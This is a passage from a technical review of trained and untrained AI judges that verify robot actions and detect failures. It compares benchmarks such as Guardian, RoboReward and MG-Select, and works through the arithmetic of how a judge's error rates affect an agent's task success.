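| I-FailSense | 90.6% | 100 of 106 | 84 of 97 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 57.6% | 26 of 106 | 91 of 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 68.0% | 98 of 106 | 40 of 97 |
| PaliGemma2, untrained | 47.3% | 63 of 106 | 33 of 97 |

I-FailSense is clearly the best judge here, but GPT-4o caught more of the mismatches because it rejected almost everything. Andrade and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards approval, in other models. The two untrained models closest to I-FailSense in accuracy failed in opposite ways.

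The detector also seemed to recognise a new type of failure. Grislain and colleagues tested it on 400 failed attempts from another simulator, mostly physical errors such as missed grasps. It caught 89%, while AHA, a model trained on failures of this kind, caught 70%. They conclude that learning to spot mismatched instructions also teaches a model to spot physical errors. However, the test contained no successful attempts, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

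The results on real robots suggest that the detector had moved some way towards rejecting everything. Grislain and colleagues ran it on recordings from DROID, a collection of real demonstrations, using two cameras as in the test on failed attempts. It rejected 127 of 138 mismatched attempts (92%) but approved only 44 of 138 matching ones (32%), for an accuracy of 62%. With one camera, accuracy was 56%. They read the low recall as difficulty in recognising failures, but by their own definition it means difficulty in recognising successes. Half the training examples were failures, so an excess of failures in training can't explain this. Perhaps the detector had learned to reject any picture that fits its text poorly, as unfamiliar pictures always do.

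Retraining only the three small classifiers on 6,000 examples from DROID, the target dataset, raised the detector's accuracy to 71% with one camera and 74% with two. Even then, the detector was only about as accurate as the untrained Qwen model, which is roughly twice its size and scored 69% and 75%.

I-FailSense performed at chance on average in FailBench. It did best on the failures that Pacaud and colleagues made from BridgeData V2, many of which are also good recordings with altered instructions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.64. The set has only 100 attempts, but the result is what one would expect from a detector that had learned to recognize failures made in one way.

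### Plans and executions

Guardian is the only one of these specialists that also judges before execution, although it judges whole plans rather than single actions. Pacaud and colleagues built its training data from successful runs in the RLBench simulator and real recordings from BridgeData V2. They created flawed plans by having a language model change one object, destination or state, or by using fixed rules to swap, delete or insert steps. They created failed executions in the simulator by changing the motion so that the gripper missed, failed to close, took the wrong object or left an object in the wrong place. They couldn't rerun the real recordings, so they altered the instruction or repeated the starting image instead. This produced about 31,000 training examples, split equally between successes and failures. A larger model wrote an explanation for each one.

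These are the accuracies on three real-world test sets from outside the training data, in per cent:

| Test set | What the model judges | Cases | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | Plans, before execution | 30 | 67 | 70 |
| UR5-Fail | Plans, before execution | 140 | 85 | 89 |
| RoboFail | Steps, after execution | 153 | 80 | 86 |
| UR5-Fail | Steps, after execution | 140 | 77 | 77 |
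| RoboVQA | Steps, after execution | 357 | 79 | 85 |

When judging plans before execution, Guardian leads GPT-4o by one plan in RoboFail and about six in UR5-Fail, and either lead could be due to chance. The robot and scenes in UR5-Fail were new to Guardian, but the kinds of errors were familiar because the faulty plans came from the same procedure as those in its training data.

In judgments made after execution, Guardian led by six points on two test sets but had no lead on UR5-Fail, where the failures happened while a policy controlled the robot. Training Cosmos-Reason2-8B on the same data produced a similar contrast. Its accuracy on UR5-Fail rose from 67% to 83% for the manufactured faulty plans but only from 59% to 65% for the real executions. The model may have learned to recognize traces of how the faulty plans were manufactured, or plans may be easier to learn to judge than executions.

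Pacaud and colleagues checked whether the failures they created were realistic. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, classified three failures from each, and found a similar mix of failure types. This is good evidence that they chose the right types, though a created failure of a realistic type can still show signs of how it was made.

Their most useful experiment varied the training data. The figures are accuracies averaged over plans and executions, in per cent:

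| Training data | RLBench failures | BridgeData failures | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 69 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
| RLBench only | 82 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 66 |
| BridgeData only | 65 | 86 | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Both | 85 | 88 | 78 | 83 | 85 |

Training on one source raised accuracy on that source by 17 points but did almost nothing for accuracy on the other. Training on the simulator alone lowered accuracy on RoboVQA by nine points. Training on both sources raised accuracy on every test set, including the three from outside both sources. The second source helps partly because it adds examples, but also because a trace that works in one source may be useless in the other. A specialist trained on one collection of failures is therefore a poor test of whether training can carry over to unfamiliar data.

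Guardian still did no better than its base model in FailBench. One reason may be that Guardian was trained on images taken before and after a single step, while most FailBench sources provide a recording of a whole attempt.

It judged executions more accurately with several camera views. Its accuracy was 72% with one view, 74% with several views joined into one picture, and 83% with each view as a separate image. Accuracy on plans rose only from 82% to 84%, as expected, since the plan examples have a single front view.

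Training did not eliminate perception errors. An annotator read 300 of Guardian's explanations and found that the verdict always followed from the explanation, but that between 68% and 93% of the errors, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the images. Training left the image encoder unchanged in both Guardian and VeGAS.

### Manufactured failures and natural ones

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to grade finished attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). It measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one, so an error of 0.665 means the model was off by about two thirds of a grade on average. The benchmark contains 2,831 attempts, and the overall error gives each source equal weight.

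| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model | 0.892 | 0.847 |

The benchmark's natural failures come from RoboArena, where people ran and graded policies. The other sources contain only successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting recordings short or writing new instructions that the robot had not fulfilled. Specialised training reduced the base model's error by 25% across all sources but by only 9% on RoboArena.

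An experiment with the smaller RoboReward-4B separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. When Lee and colleagues trained it without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that natural failures from one type of robot are too narrow to train a general judge. That may be true, but the model could also have learned that attempts from the other sources always succeed, because without the manufactured failures, every training example from those sources had a grade of 5.

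Training on manufactured failures therefore helped the model recognise manufactured failures but had no effect on how well it recognised natural ones. We don't know whether it would help with natural failures on other robots, because RoboArena uses only one type of robot.

The test set is also only partly unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues kept its task descriptions out of the training data, which makes it a fair test of new tasks. But every source in the test set also supplied training examples, so the robots and most of the surroundings were familiar. Even so, RoboReward-8B had an error of 1.200 on one set of kitchen tasks, compared with 0.283 for GPT-5.

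GPT-5 mini's second place also needs some caution. It planned the false instructions and checked the manufactured examples, and the people who verified the test set could read the reasons it gave. This involvement could explain why it beat the larger GPT-5, and could also favour RoboReward, which was trained on examples that GPT-5 mini had approved.

RoboReward-8B has done worse on other teams' data. One source in FailBench contains only failures, and RoboReward-8B caught none of the 30 there. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a rival trained judge, shows RoboReward-8B continuing to report high progress during a failed attempt.

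Warehouse data show a similar gap between manufactured and natural failures. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called ARMOR to give a verdict and an explanation, then revise both over several rounds. ARMOR does this three times in parallel and keeps the answer with the least uncertainty. The revisions mainly improve the explanations. In one simulator, a version without revisions got 89.7% of its verdicts right, compared with 91.7% for the full system.

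The comparison model was Claude 3.7, a general model from early 2025, tested both zero-shot and with three worked examples in the prompt. All four test sets contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Claude 3.7, zero-shot | Claude 3.7, three examples | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, simulated | 42.0 | 56.1 | 91.7 |
| ManiSkill, simulated | 53.8 | 62.5 | 99.0 |
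| Sparrow, real warehouse | 51.7 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| ARMBench, real warehouse | 59.0 | 65.0 | 72.5 |

ARMOR beat Claude given examples by about 36 points on the simulated failures, which a program made by disturbing scripted motions. On the real failures, it led by only about eight points. The warehouse tests are also harder because their failures are more varied, including books falling open and containers spilling.

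The three examples raised Claude's accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Some of that gain may come from showing Claude the answer format, because Qi and colleagues counted wrongly formatted answers as errors. The examples also contain hints about the failures. One describes a gripper that stopped with an offset along the y direction, which is how a program would disturb a motion. The scores with examples therefore don't show how well a model does zero-shot.

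To test ARMOR's transfer to ManiSkill and ARMBench, Qi and colleagues trained it on thousands of labels from another environment and 600 labelled examples from the target environment. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture left accuracy at chance, so the training method mattered. But neither test shows how ARMOR would perform in an environment it had never seen, and FailBench did not include it.

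The table below shows what was new to each judge. "Partly" means the training data included some examples from the new setting or of similar failures.

| Test | New policy | New tasks or wording | New scene or robot | New type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, 400 simulated failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I-FailSense, DROID before retraining | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guardian, UR5-Fail plans | No | Yes | Yes | No |
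| Guardian, UR5-Fail executions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| RoboReward, own benchmark | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| ARMOR, RLBench | No | Yes | No | No |
| ARMOR, ManiSkill | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| ARMOR, Sparrow | No | No | No | Yes |
| ARMOR, ARMBench | No | No | Partly | Yes |

The only test that changed everything contained no successes. In the next most demanding one, Guardian's executions on UR5-Fail, the specialist tied with GPT-4o.

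### A stronger untrained opponent

Most of these trained judges were compared with general models from 2024 or 2025. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares RoboReward and other trained judges with newer general models that use a better prompting method. The method's main idea is to withhold the task instruction while the model describes the recording. One call lists the objects in the scene, a second describes what the robot did, and a third writes down what success would look like and grades the description against it. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method instead withholds the attempt while the model writes the standard for success.

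Hiding the instruction matters because a model given the instruction tends to respond as if the robot is following it. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to grade the robot's progress at unfolding one. The model wrote a program that awarded points for the amount of movement between frames.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the method roughly matched RoboReward and Robometer. With GPT-6 Astra, it had the best score on all three benchmarks in the study, including RoboReward's own. The lead that training gave RoboReward on familiar robots therefore lasted less than a year. Astra is a far larger and more expensive model, so the result doesn't show that an untrained model of the same size would do better. The result also applies only to finished attempts, because there is nothing to describe before the robot has moved.

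### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have one trained verifier and one frontier general model judge proposed actions before execution, on data that neither team had used for training or adjusting prompts. The VeGAS verifier and GPT-6 Astra would be suitable choices. LangR and EB-ALFRED could serve only as a familiar reference, because the verifier learned from those simulators. Four further conditions would change the policy, the task wording, the scene, and the type of mistake, one at a time.

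The wrong actions should be ones that policies actually proposed, because artificial errors can have patterns that let a judge recognize them without assessing the action. Several people should label each action without knowing which policy proposed it. Both judges should receive the same image, history and proposed action, along with a written list of the simulator's rules, so that the verifier doesn't score higher just because its training covered those rules. The test should also include the verifier's base model without the verifier training, to separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

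Each condition would need about 256 correct and 256 incorrect actions. If both judges were right about 80% of the time, a five-point difference in balanced accuracy would then be about two standard errors. Five conditions would require 2,560 verdicts from each judge. Astra's would cost about $170 at the price Du and colleagues paid, and human labels would probably cost more.

The researchers should report true positive and true negative rates for each condition, since an average would hide a failure like that of I-FailSense, which defaulted to rejection on real recordings. If the trained verifier led only in the familiar simulators, it would have learned mainly their rules and patterns. If it also led in a new scene and on a new type of mistake, that would be strong evidence for Singhi and colleagues' view that models have to learn verification as a skill.

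## When a judge's verdicts improve what the agent does

A verifier is worth running only if the agent completes more tasks with it than without it. Suppose each candidate action is correct with probability p. The judge approves correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, so t is its true positive rate and 1 − f its true negative rate. If the agent samples until the judge approves a candidate and then executes it, the action is correct with probability

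pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are correct and approved, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are wrong but approved. The table shows the results for p = 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, although the lenient judge's rates match those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on finished software tasks.

| Judge | t | f | Executed action is correct | Ten actions in a row are correct |
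|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell right from wrong | same as f | same as t | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Lenient | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 6% |
| More discerning | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 34% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the judge multiplies the odds of a correct action by t/f. The lenient judge multiplies them by 2.1 and the more discerning one by 5.9. Halving the lenient judge's wrong approvals would double the resulting odds, while approving every correct candidate would raise them by only 6%. Wrong approvals therefore do more harm than wrong rejections, as long as the agent can easily draw another candidate.

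A judge also helps less on steps where the policy is usually wrong. At p = 0.1, only 39% of the candidates that the more discerning judge approves are correct. If one of the ten steps is that hard, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 34% to 15%.

Wrong steps do less damage in most household tasks than they do here. Many cause no lasting harm, so an agent usually succeeds more often without a judge and has less to gain from one.

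### What extra candidates can add

An agent can't sample forever. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success with N candidates, counting it as a failure if the judge approves none:

success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Here s is the share of candidates the judge approves. The first factor is the formula above, and the second is the chance that the judge approves at least one candidate. With the same illustrative judges and p = 0.6:

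| Candidates | Lenient judge | More discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

With a single candidate, both judges make the agent perform worse, because they reject some correct actions and the agent has no alternative to use instead. Iyengar found the same loss with a software agent that fixes bugs. Filtering its single attempt through a language-model judge cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. A robot could avoid this loss by falling back on the policy's usual action when the judge approves nothing.

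The lenient judge has almost reached its performance limit with four candidates. Sampling more can't raise that limit, because it adds both correct candidates and wrong ones that the judge approves.

The formula assumes that candidates for the same step are independent. Once p, t and f are fixed for that step, one candidate's correctness and verdict don't help predict the next one's. The formula also needs each step's own rates, because averages across steps can be badly misleading. In Iyengar's data, one small language model solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A robot policy that can't open a certain drawer has the same problem. No judge can help when every candidate is wrong,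 which by o3's estimate happened about 11% of the time with ten candidates in VeGAS.

Judges also make errors in common. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight approved a third of them. Asking more judges helps only if it reduces wrong approvals relative to correct ones. Iyengar shows that a majority vote of k verdicts lowers the ceiling whenever

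(wrong approvals with k) / (wrong approvals with 1) > (correct approvals with k) / (correct approvals with 1).

On those problems, going from one verdict to nine increased wrong approvals by 5.2% and correct ones by 2.6%, and success hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut wrong approvals by 25% and increased correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Before paying for extra verdicts, a developer can check on a labelled sample how they change wrong and correct approvals.

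A judge is most likely to share the policy's errors when both are the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from a judge as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For the more discerning judge above, this is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Across 37 language models and nine sets of text problems, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of unrelated models. This may partly explain why the untrained verifier in VeGAS didn't help, since it and the policy started from the same Qwen model. It can't be the whole reason, because the trained verifier started from that model too.

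Best-of-N selection usually takes the highest-scoring candidate rather than any approved one, so its success depends on how often the top-scoring candidate is right. A score can rank candidates well overall and still put a wrong one first. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time on mathematics, compared with about 81% for yes-or-no verdicts. On the science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single yes-or-no verdict.

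### Choosing by the policy's own confidence

An agent can also choose between candidates without an external judge, by using the policy's own probabilities. Majority voting is a crude way to do this, and it gained less from extra computation than VeGAS did. *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more elaborate method, MG-Select. It works with policies that write a motion as a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and give a probability for every possible token at each position.

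The simplest approach is to pick the candidate to which the policy gives the highest probability. But a policy trained on a narrow set of demonstrations often puts nearly all its probability on one motion, so the samples barely differ. MG-Select instead measures how much the policy's probabilities depend on what it knows about the task. It runs the policy twice, once normally and once with the instruction, the readings of the robot's own position, or both hidden. If P_i is the normal distribution over the token at position i and Q_i is the distribution with hidden inputs, the candidate's score is

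C = Σ_i KL(Q_i ‖ P_i), where KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ_v Q(v) log[Q(v) / P(v)].

The inner sum covers every possible token v, and the outer sum usually covers the first five positions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a policy that can't see the instruction assigns a 50% probability each to moving left and moving right. If the instruction shifts these probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, while a shift to 60% and 40% gives only 0.02. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score, the one for which the hidden information made the most difference.

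Jang and colleagues also trained policies with some inputs hidden at random, so that the masked distribution would be meaningful. These are success rates in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, after training on 100 demonstrations per task, in per cent:

| Training | Action executed | Pick-and-place tasks | All 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most probable | 17.0 | 40.2 |
| Ordinary | MG-Select | 22.6 | 43.7 |
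| Some inputs hidden | Most probable | 28.5 | 42.7 |
| Some inputs hidden | One random sample | 27.6 | 43.8 |
| Some inputs hidden | Most probable of four samples | 30.5 | 46.8 |
| Some inputs hidden | MG-Select, four samples | 31.0 | 48.1 |

Most of the improvement on pick-and-place tasks came from the changed training, which alone raised success from 17.0% to 28.5%. Across all tasks, selection added more than training did. MG-Select beat a random sample by 4.3 points, a margin too large to be chance over 3,600 trials. Its 1.3-point lead over taking the most probable of the four samples could easily be chance. Performance did not rise steadily beyond four candidates; it was 46.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 64.

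The method's other results are less convincing. On SIMPLER, MG-Select raised success from 46.9% to 50.3%, but that comparison includes the changed training. A version that used only the first token reached 52.1%. Under the published formula, all candidates at a given moment have the same first-token score, because the policy has not yet generated any tokens that could differ. That version was choosing arbitrarily, so the SIMPLER gain isn't evidence that the score works. Jang and colleagues also tuned four settings on each benchmark, with 210 possible combinations, and reported the best result.

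On a real robot arm, success rose from 37.5% to 47.9% in 96 trials of familiar tasks, again with the changed training. With unfamiliar objects and no extra training, success rose from 53% to 72% in 32 trials. Neither gain is much more than one and a half standard errors.

In the one direct comparison, MG-Select tied with an external judge, RoboMonkey's trained verifier. Success on SIMPLER was 50.7% when the verifier chose among four candidates. A decision took 1.19 seconds with the verifier, 0.88 with MG-Select and 0.62 with the policy alone. The tie is weak evidence against external judges, because the policy was unfamiliar to RoboMonkey's verifier, which also did badly with another unfamiliar policy in the CoVer experiments.

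A judge trained on outcomes has since done better. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on a policy's own successful and failed attempts, then compared it with MG-Select and three other selection methods on identical candidates. The classifier beat the best of them by up to 3.4 percentage points. It also beat a much larger judge based on a vision-language model by 4.6 points, and took less than one seven-hundredth of the time to judge.

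Park and colleagues found that the choice of candidate action matters only at a few moments, such as just before a grasp. While the arm moves through empty space, the candidates are nearly the same. The team measured how far the candidates spread apart inside the policy's network and gave moments with a wide spread more weight in training. An agent could perhaps use the same measure to consult an expensive general model only at those moments, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

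Confidence has a deeper limitation as a substitute for a judge. Wan and colleagues point out that it shows whether an action looks reliable to the policy, so a familiar kind of failure can score highly. A policy that takes "flipping tool" to mean a knife may reach for the knife with high confidence. Hiding the instruction wouldn't expose the mistake, because the motion does depend on the instruction, even though the policy has misread it. An external judge might read it correctly.

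### Acting, asking or learning

Best-of-N selection always executes one of the candidates, even when all of them are bad or the instruction has two reasonable meanings. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the judge two other options in a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot can ask the user what they meant, or ask a person to take over and show it what to do.

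The system builds on FOREWARN and uses a world model to predict the results of ten candidate motions. Gemini 3 Flash describes each result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gives each option a probability.

A general model asked directly for these probabilities tends to be overconfident. Yuan and colleagues reduce this by splitting the question. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model first lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then judges every option under each meaning:

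P(option) = Σ_meaning P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction).

Suppose all ten candidates use the right-hand hole. If the model is asked directly, it tends to approve that choice and give "none of the above" almost no probability. If the question is split into parts, the model might estimate a 70% chance that the user is right-handed and a 30% chance that the user is left-handed, so "none of the above" gets about 30%.

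These probabilities may still be wrong, so the next stage, conformal prediction, uses labelled cases to set a threshold:

1. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous. The judge makes two or three decisions in each task, and a person marked every correct option at each decision.
2. For each task, they found the lowest probability that the judge gave to any correct option and subtracted it from 1. A high score means that the judge nearly dismissed something correct.
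3. They ranked the 80 scores and took the 69th lowest as the cut-off, q. The rank comes from rounding up 81 × 0.85, where 0.85 is the coverage they wanted.
4. In a new task, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If one action remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, adds the answer to the instruction and judges again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control.

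The remaining options are guaranteed to include every correct one at least 85% of the time. If the new task comes from the same source as the 80 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 81 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 69 is 69/81, or 85.2%. Each score reflects the worst decision in a task, so the guarantee covers every decision the judge makes in that task.

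This depends on the new tasks resembling the calibration tasks and on the policy staying the same, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning. They also assume that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. The second assumption is strong, since GPT-4o misread many generated images in the FOREWARN experiments.

The 85% is also an average over all cases, including those where the robot asks for help. If the robot acted without help in half of the cases and every miss fell among them, 30% of its unaided decisions would be wrong. A developer who cares most about those decisions has to measure their error rate separately.

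Yuan and colleagues tested the system on real and simulated robots, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for each task. The table gives percentage success rates for placing a cup in one of two bins and for fitting a nut onto a peg in simulation. Several of the figures for clear instructions are calculated from the other outcomes Yuan and colleagues report.

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
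|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| Uncalibrated judge (FOREWARN) | 80 | 50 | 65 | 0 |
| Calibrated judge that can ask | 85 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

With ambiguous instructions for the nut, the uncalibrated judge did worse than having no judge, as the plain verifier seemed to do in the tool-hanging test. The judge was mostly too strict. It called for help unnecessarily in 12 of the 20 trials and chose a failing action in only three. With the cup, the same method was too lenient and chose a failing action in eight of 20 trials.

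The calibrated system's advantage is clear only in the ambiguous nut trials, where it succeeded 11 times and the uncalibrated judge never did. The other differences between the two were three trials or fewer. The calibrated system also had extra information, because the user told it which bin or direction they wanted, and no judge could work that out from "move the cup to a bin". A robot that asked every time might have done just as well, but Yuan and colleagues did not test one. Calibration should reduce how often the robot asks when the instruction is already clear. In their separate tests of the judge, their method came closest to doing this, while a version that reasoned step by step called for a question almost every time.

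When the robot needs a person to take over, a small network learns the difference between the person's movements and the policy's. Later, the robot applies this correction to half of its candidates and leaves the rest unchanged, so it keeps the abilities it already had.

Requesting help based on the judge's uncertainty also took less human effort than requesting it based on the policy's uncertainty. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of time steps with the calibrated judge, 16% with a method that asks whenever several copies of the policy disagree about the motion, and 10% when a person watched and took over at will. In the nut task, the figures were 6%, 27% and 20%. Copies of the policy can disagree about how to grip a cup even when every grip would work, so relying on their disagreement often leads to needless requests. These figures are only a rough measure of the burden on people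 because they count a question as a single time step and ignore the effort of watching.

### What to measure before using a judge

Given this arithmetic, t and f are the first things to measure. They must be measured on the agent's own candidates, because judges tend to miss more of a capable agent's mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a fixed set of software tests approved 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who improves the policy therefore has to measure the judge again. The test inputs should also match those the judge will receive in use. In one case reported by Wan and colleagues, a verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and video from a world model.

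People should label a sample of these candidates as correct or wrong, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then work out the judge's error rates separately for easy and hard steps. Using average rates, Iyengar predicted that nine verdicts would add 10 points on the science questions with 64 candidates. The real gain was 4.8 points, because the judges' error rates changed with difficulty. Predictions that used each question's own rates came within 0.2 points.

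Even careful labelling leaves a lot of uncertainty about tasks with many steps. Suppose a judge approves 15 of 100 candidate actions that a developer has labelled wrong. The true rate of wrong approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. If the judge's other figures match those of the more discerning judge, the chance of ten correct actions in a row would be between 21% and 56%. The developer can therefore use labels to rule out a bad judge with little effort, but not to determine how many more tasks the agent will complete.

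Testing whether a judge's verdicts improve what an agent does requires comparing task success with and without the judge. Both versions should have the same total computation, because an agent without a judge could use that computation for a larger policy or more samples. If the robot needs to make quick decisions, both versions should also have the same time limit. The most useful comparisons are between the judge's choice and the policy's most probable action, a random choice among the same candidates, and the candidate chosen by the policy's own confidence.

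A test also needs enough tasks to detect an improvement. VeGAS achieved a rise from 65% to 71% on LangR. Detecting a gain of that size at two standard errors takes about 480 separate tasks for each version, or usually fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

A developer can also use the test to decide how much to verify. When Iyengar counted a verdict the same as a candidate against the budget, always asking for nine verdicts on the science questions scored 3.8 points below the best division of the budget, and always asking for one scored 2.6 points below it. For the software agent, the best plan was to use no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Choosing such settings from a small labelled trial came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. None of these experiments involved robots, so the settings may not carry over,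 but a developer can run the same kind of trial with a robot's own candidates.
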